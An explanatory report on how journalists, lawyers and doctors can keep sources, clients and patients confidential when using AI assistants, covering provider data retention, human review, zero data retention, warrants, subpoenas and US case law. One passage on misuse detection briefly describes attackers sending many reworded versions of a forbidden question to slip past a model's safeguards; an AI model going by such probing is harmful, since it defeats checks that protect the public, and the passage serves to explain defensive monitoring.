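# Protecting confidential sources and privileged information when using AI assistants

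## What must journalists, lawyers and doctors keep secret, and where does an AI assistant send it?

Sources, clients and patients confide in journalists, lawyers and doctors because these professionals promise to keep what they learn secret. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are good at summarising documents, transcribing interviews, and drafting letters and notes. But most of these assistants run on computers that the company behind them (the provider) owns or rents, so whatever a professional types, uploads or records for the assistant (the prompt) leaves the office. The provider often stores prompts and answers for some time as a chat log, and others, such as the provider's staff, a court or a thief, may then gain access to it.

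Whether a professional can use an AI assistant and still keep a promise of confidentiality depends partly on the law, most of it American so far, and partly on which machines the text passes through and who runs them.

### The three promises

A reporter's promise not to name a source is the least formal of the three duties. In the United States, no licensing body can strike a reporter off for breaking it. The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) tells reporters in its ethics code to keep such promises, but it treats the code as voluntary guidance and holds that the First Amendment rules out legal enforcement, according to iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists*. But SPJ's ethics committee warns in *Anonymous Sources* that a reporter who keeps the promise may face a grand jury and then jail, and that one who breaks it may be sued. At least one source,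 who lost his job after a reporter exposed him, sued the newspaper and won.

A reporter has to hide a confidential source's identity, including any detail that points to it. The SPJ committee would not let a reporter use even a pronoun that gave away an anonymous police officer's gender. The terms of a promise of confidentiality also vary. *Using Confidential Sources*, from the Radio Television Digital News Association (RTDNA), suggests that newsrooms require reporters to tell their managers who the source is, and that reporters warn the source of this beforehand. A source who accepts those terms has agreed to let an editor or two know their identity, but few sources will have considered that a software company might receive it too.

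Lawyers in the US are bound by their state's version of the American Bar Association's model Rule 1.6. Minnesota's version, *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), prohibits a lawyer from knowingly revealing "information relating to the representation of a client" unless the client gives informed consent or a listed exception applies. The duty covers everything the lawyer learns in the matter, whatever the source, and continues after the matter ends. It also covers disclosures that are harmless in themselves but could lead someone else to the protected facts. A lawyer may discuss a case as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out who the client is. Deleting the client's name from a prompt may therefore not be enough. For example, many people in the town could identify the client from "a dentist in a town of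 4,000 whose business partner died of poisoning".

Minnesota's rule also requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. What is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without further safeguards, and how much those safeguards would cost or interfere with the lawyer's work. If someone gains access despite reasonable efforts, the lawyer has not broken the rule. A client may demand stricter measures or knowingly agree to looser ones.

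According to the summary in the American Medical Association's (AMA) *Patient Privacy and Confidentiality*, its ethics code requires doctors to keep confidential the information they gather in caring for a patient, and the patient decides, with rare exceptions, who else may have it. Two opinions in the code bear on AI tools, although the AMA wrote both in broader terms. Under the first, a doctor may let an outsider observe a consultation only if the patient explicitly agrees, the care does not suffer, and the observer accepts medical standards of confidentiality. In the second, on companies that collect data from medical records, the AMA warns that giving patient information to third parties for commercial purposes without consent undermines trust and may harm the relationship between patient and doctor. Health privacy statutes add their own requirements.

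### A duty to keep quiet and a right to refuse

All three promises are about volunteering information. People often confuse this with the separate matter of what happens when a court demands it.

The duty of confidentiality obliges a professional not to reveal what a client or patient confides. A privilege is a legal right to withhold evidence from a court. The best known, attorney-client privilege, protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule, work product, largely shields material a lawyer prepares for litigation from disclosure to the opposing side. Both are narrower than the duty. According to the legal treatise passage *§ 38.02 Professional Responsibility Distinguished*, privilege covers only communications and applies only in legal proceedings, while the ethical duty covers all the information a lawyer obtains through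 the representation and applies everywhere. Suppose a neighbour tells a defence lawyer that the client's car was missing on the night of a burglary. The lawyer may not repeat this to friends. But the neighbour is not the client, so attorney-client privilege does not cover the conversation, and a prosecutor can call the neighbour as a witness.

A document can therefore be confidential and still obtainable. Under the Minnesota rule, a lawyer ordered by a court to disclose must raise every serious objection, including privilege. If the objections fail, the lawyer must talk to the client about an appeal and may then comply. The AMA's *Opinion 3.2.1 Confidentiality* (2022) also permits doctors to disclose information to the authorities when the law requires it. The AMA's earlier *Opinion 5.05* (2012) asked doctors in that situation to notify the patient and reveal only the minimum.

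Reporters are in a harder position than lawyers and doctors when a court orders them to disclose a confidence. Almost every US state recognises a reporter's privilege, a limited right to refuse to name a confidential source, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation notes in *States must step up to protect journalist-source confidentiality* that these laws do not always stop demands for sources' names. A promise to a source usually has no exception for court orders unless the reporter negotiated one. A lawyer or doctor can obey a final order without breaking the profession's rules, but a reporter who obeys one breaks the promise, which is why some reporters have gone to jail instead.

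An AI provider holds a copy of the material but has made none of these promises. Somebody who wants the material can subpoena the provider without first going to the reporter, lawyer or doctor. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it often needs no judge's prior approval. Giving privileged material to an outsider can also make the client lose the privilege, which lawyers call waiver.

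### The path of one prompt

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, publishes enough detail to trace a paragraph of confidential text from the moment someone pastes it into the chatbot. Google and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) handle some of the steps differently.

The laptop or phone holds both the text and the answer in readable form, so anyone who can unlock it can read them, and police may seize it. Agents who searched the home of Bradley Heppner, the defendant in a New York fraud case, took devices holding about thirty-one documents of his exchanges with Claude, according to the law firm Venable in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*. They did not have to get the documents from Anthropic. On a workplace account, administrators may also have access. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lets the administrators of a business account see what its members type. A device can also pick up things that nobody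 meant to share. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may switch on by accident, for instance at a noise that sounds like "Hey Google", and that if it responds, it treats what it hears as a normal request.

Text travels encrypted between the device and the provider, so the operator of a café's wifi can usually tell that somebody is using ChatGPT but not what they typed. The text is decrypted at the edge of the provider's systems, on machines that may belong to another firm. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic, and says that business prompts sent to its US and European regional addresses are decrypted through Cloudflare's regional service. Cloudflare's machines therefore handle readable text, if only briefly. OpenAI also receives the user's IP address, the time, device identifiers and a rough location, so a reporter who never types the source's name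 may still leave a record of having been in the source's town on a particular evening.

The servers may belong to another company. In July 2026 OpenAI listed Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as cloud infrastructure suppliers for its business products. On an ordinary server the model needs readable text, so whoever controls the machine could in principle read it. Providers also advertise encryption "at rest", as OpenAI does for business data. This protects stored copies from someone who steals a disk, but normally not from the provider, whose systems must be able to decrypt them.

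After the assistant answers, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results that the model computed from the prompt, to avoid repeating work. These can stay on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours. If the user has connected outside tools, parts of the prompt may also go to the companies that run them, and each company has its own storage rules.

A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and anyone who gets into the account can read it. When businesses send prompts through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), the company by default keeps "abuse monitoring logs" containing prompts, answers and the results of automated checks, generally for up to 30 days. This varies by product, and OpenAI's audio transcription service for developers keeps no such log by default. Some business customers can get zero data retention, a contract term under which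 the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding, subject to stated exceptions. Providers do not offer it for every product. Anthropic has required 30 days' storage from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Providers run automated checks for misuse before any person reads the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, which gives providers a reason to store text for these checks. A flag can lead to a person reading the text. The checks suit these professions poorly, because a murder defendant's statement, a leaked memo on weapons and a note about a patient's overdose all contain language that the software may well flag. Switching off model training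 does not prevent this. Anthropic tells consumers that conversations its safety classifiers flag may still be used to improve its internal safety models and to enforce its policies, and Google keeps human reviewers for safety purposes even when a user has turned activity storage off.

The law professor Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read consumer chats. The providers rarely specify when a particular chat is selected for review, so users typically cannot find out. Christakis worked from published documents and did not audit the companies' internal practices, so the study shows what providers may do but not how often they do it.

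OpenAI gives four reasons for accessing chats: investigating abuse or a security incident, customer support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. Anthropic describes a narrower default, under which staff can read a consumer's chats only if the user shares them as feedback or if designated safety staff need them to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI and Google both tell users to leave out sensitive or confidential material that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google also separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This helps users who want to keep their own identity secret, but it does much less for a lawyer because, as Christakis points out, the conversation itself can contain names and unusual facts that identify people.

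Some reviewers work for other companies. OpenAI's July 2026 list names TaskUs, in the Philippines, and Accenture, in the United States, Canada and the Philippines, as content moderators for API and ChatGPT Business customers. OpenAI says it may share samples with them only when its models flag content as a violation. Consumer services can be less strict. In August 2025, *Fortune* reported that four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots had told *Business Insider* that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data appeared more often on Meta's projects than on comparable work for other clients (Smith, 2025). Four accounts are too few to show how common this was, but they show that a conversation may be read by a contract worker the user has never heard of.

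### Three ways out

A secret can escape along this path in three ways. Someone can compel its disclosure through a subpoena, a warrant (a judge's authorisation to search or seize) or a demand for evidence in a lawsuit. The provider can use or mishandle it, for example by training a model on it, showing it to a reviewer or publishing it through a faulty feature. An attacker can steal it from the provider, one of the provider's suppliers or the professional's own account.

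Protection against one of these risks does not carry over to the others. A contract that forbids a provider to train on a customer's prompts does not stop a court from ordering the provider to hand them over. OpenAI says it may keep data for as long as a lawful subpoena requires, even if the user has asked for its deletion. It also reserves the right to share consumers' data with the authorities or other third parties, without being compelled, when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Data that no longer exists is safe from all three risks, so what providers store matters a great deal.

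Paper files and office servers also leak. Richardson and Snyder (2022), in an article on lawyers' duties after a data breach, cite a report of incidents at dozens of Texas law firms, years before most lawyers had used a chatbot. A large AI provider may well be better at keeping attackers out than a small practice with a neglected server, but using one still gives investigators another place to request information.

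### Three cases

The first case is a reporter who has received an internal memo and an hour of recorded interview from a government employee, and has promised that nobody will learn who supplied them. She wants an assistant to summarise the memo and transcribe the recording. Neither contains the source's name, but the memo may have gone to only a dozen people, and the recording contains the source's voice. Broadcasters knew this problem long before AI. The RTDNA guidance tells reporters to ask what would happen if a lawyer subpoenaed the raw tapes, and whether someone could recognise the source from the outtakes. Her main worry is that an investigator who already wants to find the leaker will force disclosure of the material.

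The second is a defence lawyer. His client has written six pages about the night of the alleged crime, and the lawyer wants an assistant to turn them into a timeline and list every point where they conflict with the police report. Attorney-client privilege protects the pages as long as they stay between lawyer and client. The lawyer needs to know whether uploading them could forfeit that protection, and whether he must ask the client first.

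The third is a family doctor who wants an app to record each consultation and draft the clinical note. Nobody is looking for her patients' secrets in particular, so she worries more about the vendor misusing the recordings, or someone stealing thousands of them, than about a subpoena. The app also records everyone in the room. A patient's husband may mention his own drinking, or a daughter may describe an argument at home, and neither of them is the doctor's patient. Christakis notes that voice features in general can capture people who never agreed to be recorded, whereas a typed prompt contains only what the user chose to type.

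The doctor can easily get consent because the patient is sitting in front of her. The lawyer can usually reach his client to ask, though perhaps only during a jail's visiting hours. The reporter may create the record that identifies a source just by contacting them to ask.

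## What do AI providers keep, for how long, and who can read it?

Most AI providers erase a chat about a month after the user deletes it. They also usually keep text that a business sends through an API for about a month. But they can keep text flagged by their safety software for years, along with some copies that users rarely think about. The rules differ as much between one company's products as between companies. For example, a lawyer with a personal Claude account has quite different terms from a lawyer whose firm uses the same model through the API.

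OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough detail to set side by side:

| Service, with date of terms | Stored by default | Used for training | What stays longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans (2026) | Until the user deletes the chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | Chats under a legal demand |
| Claude, personal plans (July 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Only if the training setting is on | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; feedback, 5 years; training copies, up to 5 years |
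| OpenAI API (November 2026) | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it | No, unless the customer opts in | Logs that OpenAI needs by law or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention (November 2026) | Nothing after the response, on eligible features | No, unless the customer opts in | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
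| Claude API (December 2026) | Up to 30 days | No, unless the customer agrees | Flagged text, up to 2 years |
| Claude API with zero data retention, older models (December 2026) | Nothing after the response, on eligible features | No, unless the customer agrees | Flagged text, up to 2 years |

### Personal accounts

When a user on a Free, Pro or Max plan deletes a chat with Claude, it disappears from their chat history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days, according to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it may keep those chats for up to five years in de-identified form, meaning without the details that reveal whom a record is about. Users who later switch training off stop future use of their chats for training, but the text remains part of any model already trained on it.

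If Anthropic's safety software marks a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years from when a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. A reporter who gives a thumbs-up to a summary of a leaked memo may therefore extend how long the record is kept from one month to five years.

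The five-year period dates from 2025, when Anthropic gave its users until 28 September to decide whether to allow training, as *Anthropic Privacy Update* describes. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "will retain" data for up to five years if users had agreed to training. By July 2026, it had changed this to "may retain" and added a promise to de-identify the data. Someone who read the terms only when they signed up may be relying on outdated wording.

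In 2025, OpenAI aimed to erase deleted ChatGPT chats within 30 days. It also kept "temporary" chats, which never appear in the history, for up to 30 days.

Google and Microsoft had longer default periods that year. Google's Gemini app kept chats for 18 months unless the user picked another period, or for up to 72 hours if the user had turned off activity storage. Chats that human reviewers had read could stay for three years, even if the user deleted the original. Microsoft's consumer Copilot also kept conversations for 18 months by default. Both companies revise these terms, so anyone relying on a number should check the current notice.

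### What deleting a chat leaves behind

An assistant with a memory feature stores short notes about the user apart from the chats they came from. In 2025, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete the memories saved from it, and the user had to remove those separately. A source's first name could therefore appear in an unrelated answer months after the reporter deleted the chat that mentioned it.

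Files can also be kept on a different schedule from chats. A file that a developer uploads to OpenAI's file store stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the developer set. Shared links are riskier, because anyone who opened the link may have saved the text, and the provider cannot delete that copy. Deleting a chat also does not erase what a connected outside tool has already received.

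On a workplace account, the employer may keep its copy of the conversations the longest. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days, but an employer can download them continuously and store them for as long as it likes. Anthropic has a similar tool for administrators. When Anthropic apps such as Claude Code (for programming) and Cowork run sessions on a user's own machine, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years by default, unless the organisation has set a shorter period for its conversations, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* as it stood on 4 December 2026. Cowork sessions that run in the cloud have no default retention period. A newsroom that has never checked this setting may be building up a six-year archive of its reporters' work.

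A court can also override a deletion schedule, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

### What the API stores

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' text by default. OpenAI adopted this rule for its API on 1 March 2023. Before then, it could use API text for improvements unless the customer had opted out.

OpenAI's terms of 23 November 2026 describe two kinds of storage that a customer has to deal with. OpenAI usually keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if the company thinks this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The second kind, "application state", is the data a feature needs to work. For example, a stored conversation stays until the customer deletes it. Objects in an older feature called Assistants stay indefinitely unless someone deletes them, after which they remain for another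 30 days.

People can read some of the data that AI providers keep. In 2023, OpenAI let a limited number of its employees and outside contractors see API logs to investigate suspected abuse. Contract moderators may still receive flagged samples.

Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about how long its API keeps data. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for deleting prompts and answers, while the December 2026 developer documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, except with the newest models. Unless a contract specifies a retention period, a cautious customer should assume 30 days.

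### What zero data retention covers

Under Anthropic's original form of zero data retention, the company does not store prompts or answers after returning the response, though it may briefly hold intermediate results in memory. OpenAI's version keeps customer text out of the abuse logs and turns off storage for its main text features, even if the customer's software requests it. OpenAI also sells a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps text out of the abuse logs but does not stop OpenAI from storing application state, so a customer may still have 30 days of stored responses without realising it.

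Customers need prior approval from OpenAI to get zero data retention, and Anthropic sends applicants to its sales team. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a firm that opens a second account has to ask again. It is not available on personal plans or in the ordinary chat window of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, which is probably where most of a law firm's staff would use Claude. Qualified Enterprise accounts can get it for Claude Code through a separate offer.

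Even with the contract in place, many features fall outside it. On Anthropic's API these include:

- files uploaded for reuse, which stay until the customer deletes them or they expire;
- batch jobs, which Anthropic stores for 29 days;
- code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, where data can stay for up to 30 days;
- connections to outside tools.

The software does not generally stop a customer from using these features. A developer at a legal technology company could add file uploads to its product, and Anthropic would start storing clients' documents without any error message appearing. Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data is stricter, because the API rejects most requests that use a feature outside the agreement.

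Even with zero data retention, Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. This is the exception that matters most for these professions, because they handle a good deal of text that such systems may flag, including some of their most sensitive material.

OpenAI's stated exceptions are narrower. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possibly showing it and has a person review it, whatever the contract says. A paediatrician's photograph of a child's injuries could conceivably be flagged by mistake. Under what it calls "Safety Retention", OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for a particular model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand, and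 may then keep flagged text and have people read it.

### The newest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required business customers to accept 30 days of data storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By default, this applies even to customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic calls the models with this requirement Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 joined the list on 9 November 2026. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

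Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic hopes to catch misuse by comparing stored requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. By default no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after a flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do.

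Some customers refused the condition. TokenKarma, a technology blog, relayed a report by *The Verge* that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of it but left the other Claude models available. Other customers told Anthropic that they would need their own staff to do any reviewing, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

Anthropic's answer, announced on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), is to move the stored text into the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the text, but any flags go to the customer. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Customers choose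 the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately, so a law firm that wants no Anthropic employee reading its text has to select the automated review too.

Anthropic also calls this arrangement zero data retention, which is confusing because a log of the text exists, held by the customer instead of Anthropic. The Stack points out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. This is a real improvement for a law firm, because a thief or an investigator who reaches Anthropic's storage will not find the log there. But the firm now has a record that it may not have had before, and somebody could demand it from the firm.

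OpenAI did not impose a general storage rule. In August 2026 it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models. The promise names no model, so it should also cover newer ones such as GPT-6.2. To find patterns across requests, OpenAI designed a system called Private Safety Processing, which also uses storage that the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI may therefore learn that a newspaper's account triggered a serious warning, but not which document caused it. OpenAI can also require some customers to let it store the text on its own systems. That text is encrypted, and human reviewers may not read it unless the law requires it.

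Until Anthropic's new system is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no storage, but only for their own internal business applications. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says this option ends on 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1. These arrangements are built for large organisations and aren't available to a freelance reporter on a personal plan.

### The company behind the app

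Many lawyers and doctors use AI only through a specialist vendor's product for legal research, transcription or clinical notes. The vendor sends their text to a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, under a contract that the lawyer or doctor has not seen. At least two companies then handle the text, each on its own terms.

Suppose the family doctor's note-taking app runs on OpenAI's API with default settings. The vendor sends the recording to OpenAI's transcription service, which keeps no copy and no log. It then sends the transcript to OpenAI's Responses service to draft the note. OpenAI keeps a log of that request for up to 30 days and, unless the vendor has turned storage off, also keeps the response for at least 30 days. OpenAI may therefore still have the text of what the patient and her husband said after discarding the recording. The vendor may keep both the recording and the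 transcript for as long as its contract with the doctor allows.

A vendor that advertises "zero data retention" may be describing only its agreement with the model provider, which doesn't cover the vendor's own database. The agreement may also not cover every model. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend zero data retention for the Fable models to their business customers, but only on terms it has agreed with the vendor. If OpenAI withdraws zero data retention, it notifies its customer, the vendor, so the doctor finds out only if the vendor passes the message on.

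Sometimes a cloud company also handles the data. Claude runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the data processor, the company that handles the text on the customer's behalf, depends on the service. It is Anthropic when a firm buys Claude through Microsoft's Foundry, and Amazon when it uses Amazon Bedrock. Google offers one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages itself. With Fable 5.1, Amazon's cloud, AWS, has a mode in which it keeps prompts and answers inside its own systems for human safety review. A vendor using that mode could truthfully tell a law firm that Anthropic stores none of the firm's documents, although AWS keeps them and a reviewer may read them.

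## Can a court or the police obtain chats from an AI provider?

Police in the United States can get a user's chats from an AI provider with a warrant. Government agencies asked OpenAI for chats 146 times in the first half of 2026. An opponent in a lawsuit will usually find it easier to demand the chats from the user than from the provider. But if the provider itself is being sued, a court can order it to hand over chats from millions of people who have nothing to do with the case.

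### What the police need

The main US law on this is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It prohibits companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing them, with exceptions, and sets out what the government needs before it can force a company to hand over data.

A subpoena, the weakest tool, gets investigators details about the account but not the conversations. OpenAI gives the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as examples. Those details can be enough to expose a source. If a whistleblower drafted a tip in ChatGPT under a made-up username, the payment record may show their real name.

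To get a court order under the Act, investigators have to show a judge specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. This is easier than showing probable cause, and the order can get them fuller records of how someone used an account. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires a search warrant or its equivalent for prompts, answers and uploaded files.

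The Act itself lets investigators obtain some stored messages without a warrant. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and technology companies have commonly insisted on one since. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" (Riana Pfefferkorn, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, 2026).

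Investigators can also stop a provider from deleting data while they apply for a warrant. On a valid request, OpenAI's US company preserves a user's data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators ask again. If a lawyer deletes a chat after the request arrives, OpenAI will still have it, even though the lawyer can no longer see it. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI and Anthropic may disclose data without a legal order.

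A gag order forbids the provider to tell the user about a demand. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to notify users unless the law prohibits it or the circumstances are exceptional, and OpenAI says it also notifies them once a gag order expires. Notice matters because the user is often the only person who knows that a chat contains something privileged. For example, Richard Kim, a former chief executive whom US prosecutors accuse of defrauding investors, learned in 2026 that the government had demanded his data from OpenAI. His lawyers objected that the data would reveal his privileged communications with them. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided the matter (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). If a gag order had kept the demand from Kim, he could not have objected, and OpenAI had no way of knowing what he had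 discussed with his lawyers.

### Does a law from 1986 cover chatbots?

These rules protect chats only if the Stored Communications Act applies to AI providers. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), no reported decision has directly addressed whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a protected "electronic communication".

The Act covers companies that let users send or receive electronic communications and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. ChatGPT seems to do both, because it passes messages back and forth and keeps a history of them. Pfefferkorn answers the objection that Congress had messages between people in mind by pointing out that courts have treated traffic between browsers and websites as electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though a computer answers there too. Courts have also counted search queries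 as the "contents" of a communication, the category the Act protects most. She argues that the chatbot's answers qualify as well, since they also convey the substance of the exchange.

Federal investigators appear to agree. In 2025, a homeland security agent cited the Act as the basis for a warrant application to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant.

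According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, lawyers on a 2026 conference panel also thought that many chatbots fall under the Act, but conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated. They noted that the Act has no rule for excluding evidence that the police obtained in breach of it. A defendant who wants the chats kept out of a trial therefore has to rely on the Constitution.

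### Does typing something into a chatbot give up the right to privacy?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant. But under the third-party doctrine, people may lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s, when it let the government obtain, without a warrant, a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips (*United States v. Miller*) and the numbers a person had dialled (*Smith v. Maryland*). If the doctrine covered everything people give to companies, no chat with an AI assistant would have this protection.

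The U.S. Supreme Court has since limited the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police need a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records from a mobile operator. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone near the bank, including Okello Chatrie's. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though Chatrie had switched on the tracking feature and the data covered only about two hours. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers.

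An uploaded document is very close to those examples, but a typed question is closer to a web search, where the law is less favourable to users. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches, as Fallon notes. Justice Alito warned in his dissent in *Chatrie* that the majority's reasoning could extend to Google searches and Amazon purchases, but wrote that the decision doesn't ostensibly change their status. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts that courts will be more likely to protect material the more users treat it as their own, or the more it reveals about their lives.

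On that reasoning, the defence lawyer's six pages from his client have a stronger claim to protection than a reporter's one-line question about which officials work in a particular office. Connecting other tools to the chatbot might weaken the claim. The panel that Perkins Coie describes suggested that a court could find no reasonable expectation of privacy if many companies' software had access to the data.

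The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not protect a person's chats from a former business partner who wants them for a lawsuit. The police can still apply for a warrant to get the chats.

### Warrants that start from a prompt

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. An ordinary warrant names a suspect's account, but in this case investigators had a prompt and no name.

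Homeland security agents obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data while trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts and the answers. The warrant covered the account behind those prompts, including its other conversations and the names, addresses and payment data linked to it. OpenAI apparently responded with a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*.

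Pfefferkorn, who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thinks this warrant was narrow enough. The answers were long and unusual, so they were very unlikely to lead to the wrong person. She is concerned about what she calls "reverse prompt warrants", which would require a provider to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt. Police already make similar demands of search engines. A demand for everyone who searched for a street address before an arson might identify the arsonist, but also a taxi driver, a pizza delivery driver and guests on their way to a party.

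Pfefferkorn asks whether judges will approve such warrants as readily as many have approved warrants for search-engine queries, and whether prosecutors will look for a judge who will. She also asks how far back OpenAI can search its stored chats for a phrase. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but it is unclear how the company would apply this to a prompt that hundreds of people had typed. Pfefferkorn also wonders whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at prompts about protests or abortion, and whether it would challenge a gag order for the user.

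Such a warrant could be worse for the reporter with the leaked memo than one for her own account. The government also has the memo, so it could ask a provider which accounts had uploaded a document containing a particular sentence from it. It could then learn her name, or the source's, without having suspected either of them. None of the cases described here involved such a request.

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant for phones near the bank was specific enough and had probable cause at each step, so the decision doesn't settle whether these warrants are legal. Google's experience suggests that demand can grow quickly. It received its first location warrant of this kind in 2016, then 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved the location records from its servers to users' own devices, and it says that it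 can no longer answer such warrants. An AI provider that stores readable chats on its servers would still be able to answer a similar warrant for those chats.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests every six months:

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for chats or files | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
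| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the company's newest figures. Requests for chats and files rose about elevenfold in 18 months, although they are still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 agency requests for content, affecting 84 accounts, and in response to one of ten emergency requests.

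Anthropic's figures are much smaller. In late July 2026, the newest report on its transparency page covered the second half of 2025. Anthropic received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. It provided data in response to only seven of 20 agency requests for account details. It also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts.

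The US government lets companies report secret national security demands only as ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in 2024, the latest year it has reported. Either company may have received none in those periods.

Investigators can also get chats by sending demands to the user, the user's employer, or a separate company whose app uses the model. The counts don't include those demands, or any from private litigants.

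### When the other side in a lawsuit wants the chats

The Stored Communications Act makes exceptions for law enforcement but not for civil lawsuits, so courts have repeatedly blocked civil subpoenas to companies for the contents of users' messages. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California held that Facebook and MySpace could not hand over private messages in response to a civil subpoena. If the Act covers chatbots, a husband's lawyer in a divorce case couldn't obtain the wife's chats from OpenAI without her consent.

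An opponent in a lawsuit can still ask the user for the chats. In civil cases each side must hand over relevant documents that it controls, and Colorado Lawyer argues that this includes a chat history that a user can log in and download. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a court ordered the city to authorise the release of text messages held by its pager company. A Kansas court went further in 2012 and made a litigant consent to his email provider's release of his messages. The bar on disclosure by the provider therefore protects parties to a lawsuit much less than it appears to. The user can still object that the chats are privileged, but has to argue for that objection.

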